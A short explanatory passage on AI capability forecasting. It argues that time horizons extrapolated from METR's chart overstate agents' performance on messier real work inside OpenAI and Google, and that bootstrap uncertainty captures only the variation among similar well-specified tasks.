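*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on work inside the two companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These gaps are far larger than the bootstrap could produce, but the bootstrap only covers the uncertainty from drawing other tasks like METR's, which are self-contained and have clear instructions. METR warns that most real work is messier and that agents do worse on messy tasks. The 3.6-month doubling time is good evidence of rapid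 progress on well-specified software tasks, but much weaker evidence of how quickly agents are improving at the work inside those companies.
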